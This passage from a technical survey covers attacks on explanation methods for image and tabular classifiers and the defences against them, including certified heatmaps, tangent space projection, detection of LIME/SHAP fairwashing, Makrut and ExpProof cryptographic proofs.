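Operators could also pick the explanation method, or its settings, at random for each picture. If they choose among four methods and the attacker has forged the explanation for only one, the forgery appears in a quarter of cases on average, or more often if some of the methods are related. That may be often enough for an attacker who can submit many pictures. Random choice also makes clean cases harder to compare with each other, because different methods produce different heatmaps for the same picture.

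Rieger and Hansen found that averaging the attacked method with others gave a more robust heatmap than switching to a different method. Averaging therefore seems preferable to choosing a method at random when inputs are perturbed. Neither defence helps once the attacker has trained a model to fool every method in the set.

### Adapting a guarantee for predictions

The defences discussed so far have only been tested in experiments, so a better attack could defeat them. Randomised smoothing, which researchers developed to protect predictions, offers a provable guarantee. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most frequent label. If that label is frequent enough, no perturbation of the input below a certain size can change the output.

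*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* adapts this idea to heatmaps. In its experiments, ordinary adversarial training, a defence for predictions, did not carry over to heatmaps by itself. After an attack on Simple Gradients on handwritten digits, 57.3% of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter for a normal network, and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. Ivankay and colleagues saw a larger gain on digits, but they used Integrated Gradients and a different attack.

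The proof relies on a property of Gaussian noise. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 has an average of $p$ over noisy copies of an input. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $\rho$, the average can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\rho/\sigma)$ and rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\rho/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When $\rho$ is small relative to $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the original and attacked inputs have distributions that overlap so much that no such score can have very different averages over them.

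This can guarantee that a minimum number of the $K$ highest-ranked features stay in the top $K$. Suppose the seven highest averaged scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, with $K=4$ and $\rho/\sigma=0.25$. An attack can lower the third score from 0.80 to no lower than 0.72, and raise the fifth from 0.50 to no higher than 0.60. The first three features therefore stay ahead of all features ranked fifth or lower.

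At least three of the original top four features therefore remain, because the first three stay ahead of every feature originally ranked fifth or lower. The fourth could drop out, since its score could fall from 0.60 to 0.50 while the fifth's rises to 0.60. If the attacker may move the input twice as far, only two of the original four are guaranteed to remain.

In general, the theorem guarantees an overlap of at least $i$ features if

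$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_{[i]})-2\rho/\sigma\big)\ \ge\ \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

where $\bar h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest averaged score. The factor of 2 covers one score falling while another rises. As stated, the theorem can never certify all $K$ features, since for $i=K$ it compares a feature with itself.

### What the guarantee costs

A computer can only estimate the averages from a finite number of copies. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them together. With 50 copies, the usual number for SmoothGrad, and 95% confidence, each estimate may be off by up to 0.395. Two scores must then differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the theorem to separate them. With 8,192 copies the error falls to 0.031, but the heatmap takes over 160 times as much computation.

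Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad had no useful guarantee. A likely reason is that a few extreme gradients set the scale and squeeze all other scores towards zero. The researchers therefore introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad. It scores the features with the largest gradients in each noisy copy, for example the top 10%, as 1 and all others as 0. A feature's averaged score is then the share of copies in which it scored 1. This produced useful guarantees on ImageNet photographs, and the heatmaps still looked good.

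Those guarantees covered perturbations with a total length of up to 0.03, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker could change 58 of an image's 150,528 colour values by 1/255 each. The attacks in earlier sections often changed every value by up to 8/255, which gives a total length of up to about 12, or 400 times the limit. In attack experiments on CIFAR-10 with perturbations larger than the guarantees cover, the method was clearly more robust than SmoothGrad, but no proof covers that result. In the same experiments, it did no better than an older version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients.

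Because the guarantee holds whether or not the attack changes the label, it limits dual attacks as well as prediction-preserving ones.

### Certificates for single pixels

Later certificates mostly tightened the bound or replaced the overlap with another measure of similarity, but they still gave one number per image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. It uses a technique from image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The two classes here are "among the top $K$ per cent" and "not among them".

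The operator computes heatmaps for 100 noisy copies and checks how consistently each pixel falls into one class. If the share of copies is above a threshold $\tau$ with enough statistical confidence, the pixel receives a certificate. Otherwise the method abstains and shows the pixel in grey. A certified pixel keeps its class for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

The default settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$ give a radius of 0.10 at a confidence level of 99.9%. A doctor could see which parts of a highlighted region are certain to stay highlighted, which a guarantee of 70% overlap would not show.

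The technique treats the explanation method as a black box, so it also works for GradCAM, for which the curvature bounds gave no guarantee. Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks, including a vision transformer. At input resolution, almost no pixels could be certified with Simple Gradients or Integrated Gradients. The results were much better with LRP and with RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records how the output changes. Coarser heatmaps from a network's last layers were generally easier to certify.

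A heatmap could have a high share of certified pixels and still be uninformative. With Simple Gradients at the last layer of a ResNet-18, most pixels were certified because the heatmap showed nearly the same grid pattern every time. The researchers detected this by joining four photographs of different classes into one picture and checking whether the certified pixels lay in the photograph that matched the class. The grid patterns scored close to chance. RISE and LRP offered the best balance of certified stability, finding the right photograph and highlighting pixels that mattered to the prediction.

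The certified radius of 0.10 is still small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows an attacker to change about 650 of them by one step of brightness each. The radius is larger than the 0.03 in the 2019 experiments, but less than a hundredth of the length of a typical attack in the earlier sections. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed heatmap, so an operator who displays the ordinary one has no guarantee for what people see.

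### An exact guarantee from flat facets

For ReLU networks, a defender can prove something stronger without any sampling, because the gradient stays exactly the same within each flat facet. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its facet:

$$\hat\epsilon=\min_{i}\frac{|z_i|}{\lVert\nabla z_i\rVert}$$

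Here $z_i$ is the value that enters the $i$-th neuron's ReLU. An edge is where one of these values reaches zero. If a neuron has a value of 0.6 and a gradient of length 3, the input must move by at least 0.2 to reach that neuron's edge. A second neuron with a value of 0.01 and a gradient of length 2 has its edge 0.005 away, so the guarantee extends only that far.

The guarantee depends on the smallest distance, so a single neuron close to zero ruins it, and a large network has many neurons. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found the facets of normally trained networks too small for meaningful guarantees, even in simple networks with one hidden layer. Both papers therefore train networks to have larger facets, which means the defence now changes the model. Lee and colleagues scaled their training to residual networks and 299-by-299-pixel images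 by using a random sample of the required gradients.

| | Flat facets | Top-$K$ overlap | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Each class's whole gradient | A minimum number of top features | The class of each certified pixel |
| Explanation methods | Simple Gradients for a fixed class | Any method with bounded scores, after smoothing | Any method, after smoothing |
| Type of network | ReLU or similar | Any | Any |
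| Certainty | Complete | 95% in the experiments | 99.9% in the experiments |

None of these guarantees protects against an attacker who manipulates the model, because a forged heatmap can be just as stable as a true one. A visible trigger also changes the input by far more than any of the certified radii.

### Projecting the heatmap onto real data

Tangent space projection is meant to defend against an attacker who trains the model. It builds on the result that such an attacker can freely choose the gradients that point off the surface where real data lie. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* illustrates the problem with a bank that discriminates against women. Its loan model computes a score from sex, income and taxes paid, with weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The gradient shows these weights, so sex dominates the explanation.

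Suppose every applicant pays exactly 40% of income in tax. Then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and the explanation now makes the model appear to rely almost entirely on financial information.

The defence removes the part of the gradient that points off the sheet. In this example, real applicants can differ only in sex and in income and taxes, which change together at a fixed ratio. Projecting the manipulated gradient onto these two directions gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so sex again has the largest value. Projecting the honest model's gradient gives the same result. In general, two smooth models that agree on all real data also have the same gradient along the sheet, so the bank cannot change the projected explanation without changing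 some of its decisions.

Images give an attacker even more room than the loan data. If the data lie on a sheet of $d$ dimensions and each picture has $D$ colour values, the paper proves that a manipulated model can bring its heatmap to within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of any target, after suitable rescaling. For a picture with 3,072 values and a sheet of 30 dimensions, that is about 0.01. Projection keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along the 30 directions in which the data constrain the model. The paper also reports that projected explanations are significantly more robust, both in theory and in experiments.

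The projected heatmap is also an imperfect account of the model. In the loan example, it gives taxes a weight of 0.03, although the honest model ignores them. The projection cannot distinguish between features that always vary together. It also leaves out directions off the sheet that influence the output, and an adversarial perturbation may use those directions.

The operator must also know the shape of the sheet. One equation describes it for the loan data, but for photographs the operator has to estimate it around each picture from other pictures, and an error in the estimate lets part of the forged gradient back in. Because the estimate comes from data and not from the model, Noppel expects projection to work in principle against manipulated models. Projection does require data that the attacker has not tampered with.

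Explanation backdoors are harder for projection to defend against than the dishonest bank. The proof concerns models that agree on real data, but a picture with a trigger may lie off the sheet of real data, where the attacker can choose how the model behaves. The attacker could then forge the gradient in the directions that the projection keeps. Projection should therefore protect the heatmaps of ordinary pictures better than those of triggered ones, which a test on Noppel's backdoors could check.

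## Protecting LIME, SHAP and audits

Most of the defences so far only work for someone who can look inside the model, or at least trust its operator. A regulator, or a customer whose loan a bank has refused, can usually do neither. They can still use LIME and SHAP, but then they depend on the operator's honesty. As Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof*, a bank has an incentive to give explanations that nobody can contest, because a truthful one might help a customer prove discrimination in court.

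### A linear model of one decision

LIME makes its altered copies of a person's record by adding random noise to the values, instead of greying out patches as it does for images. It then fits its linear model to the system's answers by solving

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w^{\top}z\big)^2+\Omega(w)$$

Here $x$ is the original record, $z$ runs over the copies, $f(z)$ is the system's answer for $z$, and the weights $w$ are the explanation. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of features small. The factor $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-\lVert x-z\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$ gives nearby copies more influence. It is about 0.37 for a copy at distance $\sigma$ and 0.02 at distance $2\sigma$.

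SHAP solves a similar problem with weights from game theory. In each copy, it keeps some of the person's values and replaces the others with typical values from a background dataset.

Suppose a model predicts from race alone whether a defendant will reoffend. Changing the defendant's age or number of convictions doesn't affect the prediction, so LIME gives almost all the weight to race, and an auditor can see the problem without access to the model.

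### A system that recognises the copies

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how an operator can hide such a bias by fairwashing. The copies look unlike real people. Noise may turn a yes/no answer stored as 1 into 0.3, or give a 19-year-old thirty convictions. An ordinary classifier can learn to spot such records, and the operator can use it as a switch between two models:

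$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real person}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased model and $\psi$ is a harmless one, which LIME then explains instead.

One test used COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The biased model labelled African-American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The harmless model used an invented yes/no feature unrelated to race. In one example, the attack reduced the size of LIME's weight for race from 0.42 to 0 and raised the weight of the invented feature from 0 to 0.42.

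The table gives the share of test cases in which the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first. That feature was race in the first two datasets and sex in the third. The last column shows how often the system built to deceive SHAP still made the same decisions as the biased model on real cases.

| Dataset | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Biased decisions kept (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
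| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to deceive LIME kept all of the biased decisions. SHAP's copies are more realistic, so the switch more often confuses them with real people and gives some real people the harmless model's decision. The version built to deceive SHAP therefore lost some of the biased decisions, though how many is uncertain. When Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, the system kept 97% of the biased decisions on the crime data.

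Changing LIME's settings did not help the auditor. The attack worked equally well with kernel widths from a fifth of the default to slightly above it. Using a second explainer was more useful. Systems built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, though some built to deceive SHAP also deceived LIME. An operator who expects both explainers could probably train the switch on both kinds of copy.

### More realistic copies

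The attack depends on how accurate the switch is. Slack and colleagues tested switches with a range of F1 scores, a measure that counts both missed copies and false alarms. LIME was very vulnerable once the score exceeded 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but only a very accurate switch hid race from it completely.

An auditor can therefore weaken the attack by generating copies that resemble real data. Carmichael and Scheirer describe several explainers that do this and reduce the attack's effect. Neighborhood SHAP takes its replacement values from people similar to the one whose prediction is being explained, though it is unclear whether its explanations keep all the properties of ordinary SHAP. CLIME lets experts write rules that exclude impossible records, but it works only on discrete data. EMaP chooses perturbations that better preserve the shape of the data.

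For images, Noppel presents POMELO, which uses a generative model to redraw the whole picture in many realistic variations. It then measures how much each segment has changed and fits a linear model to these differences. Ordinary LIME replaces about half of the segments with a constant colour, which makes the pictures unrealistic. It also rarely tests what happens without a feature that spans several segments. If a person's hair covers five segments, for example, LIME removes all five in only about one copy in 32. Black replacement segments also made a face classifier predict black hair more often.

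Realistic sampling requires realistic data to train the generative model. Noppel recommends using the classifier's own training data, but an outside auditor rarely has it and can't rely on a dishonest operator to supply it. Like tangent space projection, realistic sampling also can't separate features that always vary together.

In 2020, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani proposed ROPE, which changes how the explainer fits its simple model, the surrogate. Noppel describes it as adversarial training of the surrogate, so that it still matches the system on inputs unlike the training data. This should make explanations more reliable when the data shift without an attack. But if the system has a switch that sends unusual inputs to the harmless model, ROPE could make the explanations more misleading, because a surrogate that matches the system on those inputs describes the harmless model more faithfully.

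### Looking for answers that do not fit

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the usual copies and look for implausible answers instead. The auditor collects realistic records and asks the system to decide each one. For any new record, their method, KNN-CAD, finds the 15 most similar records and compares the decisions:

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance from the new record to the farthest of these neighbours with the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the farthest with a different decision. Suppose the system labels a copy "low risk". Its farthest high-risk neighbour is at a distance of 1, and its farthest low-risk neighbour is at a distance of 4. The score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which is suspiciously low.

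To detect an attack, the auditor compares these scores for real records and the explainer's copies by measuring the area between the two cumulative distributions, which is essentially the difference between the average scores. To repair an explanation, the auditor discards copies with low scores and generates new ones until there are enough.

The table shows results for attacks with one harmless feature. The last three columns give the rank correlation between the explanation and the features that really decided the outcome. This correlation can't reach 1, because only one feature matters and the order of the others is arbitrary.

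| Explainer and dataset | Detection score: honest | Detection score: attacked | Correlation: honest | Correlation: attacked | Correlation: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
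| SHAP, German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The repair recovered most of what the attack had hidden. Detection was also reliable for SHAP, where any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separated honest from attacked systems on all three datasets. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12. The scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs, so an auditor who set a single LIME threshold in advance could easily get it wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset would allow a wider range, except on the crime data.

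The method doesn't need much data. On COMPAS it worked almost as well with 10% of the records, and the detection score stabilized after about 1,000 copies. But the queries may alert the operator, so Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to send them slowly.

They did not test operators who use the attack only some of the time. If a bank forges explanations for one applicant in ten, averaging over all applicants shrinks the signal to about a tenth. An auditor could compute the score for each applicant separately, since LIME makes thousands of altered copies of each applicant's data, but nobody has reported how well that works.

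### Forged probabilities behind unchanged decisions

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) presents Makrut, an attack on LIME that needs no second model. It exploits the difference between the class a model predicts and the probability it assigns to that class.

Suppose a bank approves any loan applicant whose predicted probability of repaying is above 0.5. One applicant has a probability of 0.90. Changing the applicant's sex lowers it to 0.60, and changing the income lowers it to 0.88, so LIME ranks sex first. If the bank retrains the model so that these two effects swap, LIME ranks income first. Both models approve the applicant and both altered versions, so a check of the bank's decisions finds no difference.

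Hegde and colleagues used the gap to make a model's explanations uninformative, to hide the features an unfair model relies on, and to produce a chosen explanation when a trigger is present. Noppel lists manipulating training data, as well as manipulating models, as a way to carry out the attack, which suggests that tampering with the data may be enough in some cases.

Judging by how they work, the defences built against the switch would probably not stop Makrut, though none of their tests included it. More realistic copies don't remove the difference between probabilities and classes. KNN-CAD compares decisions, which the attack leaves unchanged, and ROPE would fit its surrogate to the forged probabilities.

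An auditor could fit LIME to the decisions themselves, coded as 0 and 1. In the loan example, this removes the forgery but leaves nothing to explain, because every copy gets the same decision. This approach would be more useful for applicants close to the threshold.

Forged probabilities also can't hide everything. Suppose a decision depends on sex alone, all features are yes/no, and the copies contain every combination equally often. Let $r$ be 1 for one sex and −1 for the other, let $v$ code any other feature in the same way, and let $p$ be the probability. Sex determines which side of 0.5 the probability falls on, so $(p-0.5)\,r=|p-0.5|$, and the weights in an unpenalised linear fit satisfy

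$$w_{\text{sex}}=2\,\mathbb{E}\,|p-0.5|\ \ge\ 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p-0.5)\,v\big]=w_v$$

No other feature can rank above sex as long as the decisions on the copies stay the same. To hide such complete reliance on one feature, the operator also has to change some of those decisions, and KNN-CAD may detect the changes. Realistic sampling and anomaly detection are therefore still somewhat useful against the crudest discrimination, even if the operator forges probabilities.

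### When the operator is the attacker

Defences against adversarial examples and backdoors help little here, because the operator would have to install them. Adversarial training and input cleaning also protect against perturbed inputs, whereas the people harmed by a biased system submit ordinary, unaltered records. Backdoor detectors such as Neural Cleanse need the model's gradients, which outsiders rarely get. They also search for a pattern that leads to one class, but any record that looks artificial triggers Slack and colleagues' switch to the harmless model, which gives varying answers.

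The switch is an anomaly detector, like those that reject adversarial inputs. An honest operator who blocks unusual inputs for security would interfere with LIME too, which makes bad intent harder to prove. Anomaly detection can also help the auditor, but Carmichael and Scheirer had to redesign it to judge a system's answers instead of its inputs.

Continuous monitoring has the same limitation. Noppel recommends it because someone may replace all or part of a model after the first check, or corrupt its weights through the hardware. Repeated checks can reveal such changes to the operator, but a dishonest operator can ignore the result.

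Outsiders can monitor a system only through its answers. An auditor could collect past decisions from customers and resubmit the same records. Different answers would show that the operator had changed the model or was using another one for the audit. This check would not expose an attack that sends real records to a biased model and the artificial ones generated by LIME and SHAP to a harmless model, because the resubmitted records are real and would get the same answers as before.

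### Checking explanations from outside

Noppel describes another form of fairwashing, in which the operator builds many fair-looking surrogates of the biased model. The operator then explains the model's decision about each customer with the surrogate whose prediction best matches that decision.

A single fair surrogate would be easier to expose. Suppose a bank approves 70% of men and 40% of women, and a surrogate approves 55% of each. The surrogate must differ from the bank's real decisions for at least 15% of the men and 15% of the women. An auditor who can compare the two on many applicants will find these differences. If the bank can choose a new surrogate for every customer, each explanation matches the decision it explains, and the auditor sees no differences. An auditor should therefore require one fixed surrogate for everyone.

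Another option is to check whether explanations contradict each other. If a bank tells one customer that a high income and no missed payments were enough for approval, it should not refuse another customer who meets both conditions. Yadav and colleagues object that such consistency checks put the burden of proof on customers, who would have to collect many decisions and explanations. They also cite a 2024 finding by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that auditing local explanations this way is hard.

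The more specific explanations are, the less often two of them can contradict each other, because each applies to fewer people. For example, if an explanation applies only to people who match a customer on 15 yes/no features, and those features are independent and evenly split, only one other person in 32,768 qualifies.

Comparing a model's explanations with those of other models also has limits. Carmichael and Scheirer describe experiments by Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, who used 35 networks as a reference to detect manipulated GradCAM heatmaps. Schneider and colleagues concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject matter, especially if the manipulation is infrequent.

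Some audits may not need the explanation. The biased COMPAS model labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else, so comparing outcomes by race would expose it. Forged LIME weights don't affect that comparison, and the biased model would process realistic test records. But the auditor needs to know each person's race and have a representative sample. Baniecki and Biecek also describe attacks on fairness measures, and biased sampling can distort an audit's results. Group comparisons also don't show why the bank refused an individual customer a loan.

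### Proving how an explanation was computed

ExpProof uses cryptography to limit what a model's operator can change. Before any customer applies, a bank using it publishes a commitment to its model. This commitment hides the weights but prevents the bank from replacing them later. The bank also fixes LIME's settings, since it could otherwise choose settings that make discrimination harder to see.

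The customer receives an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof with each decision. The proof shows that the bank ran the agreed version of LIME on the committed model, without revealing the weights. Yadav and colleagues had to solve two practical problems to make this work.

A bank could generate many sets of random copies and keep the set that gives the most convenient explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to a secret random number in advance and the customer sends another. The sum of the two numbers determines the copies, so neither side can control which copies are generated.

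Fitting the linear model inside the proof would also be slow. The bank instead fits it outside the proof and supplies a lower bound on the value of any solution. If the bank's solution has a value of 10.00 and the bound is 9.99, the customer knows that the fit is within 0.01 of the best possible.

The researchers tested ExpProof on income and credit data with 14 to 23 features per person. For neural networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes, so customers could easily check one. But the networks had only two layers of 16 neurons, and LIME used 300 copies, compared with 5,000 in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments. Converting the weights to a form the proof software accepts also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

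They also tried a version of LIME for customers far from the decision boundary, because the altered copies of their records might all get the same answer. It moves away from the customer's record in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the closest point where it changed. These explanations were at least as faithful as ordinary LIME's, but each proof took almost five minutes.

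ExpProof stops a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from replacing the model after an audit. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could commit to a model trained to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations. A single network might learn to imitate Slack and colleagues' whole arrangement, including the switch. Makrut poses the same problem, and Hegde and colleagues warn against relying on such explanations even if the answers verifiably come from the right model.

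Yadav and colleagues say that proofs of training are still needed. These would let a bank show that it obtained the weights from committed data by a stated procedure. An auditor could then rule out a hidden term in the training loss that forges explanations, but would still have to check the data for poisoning.
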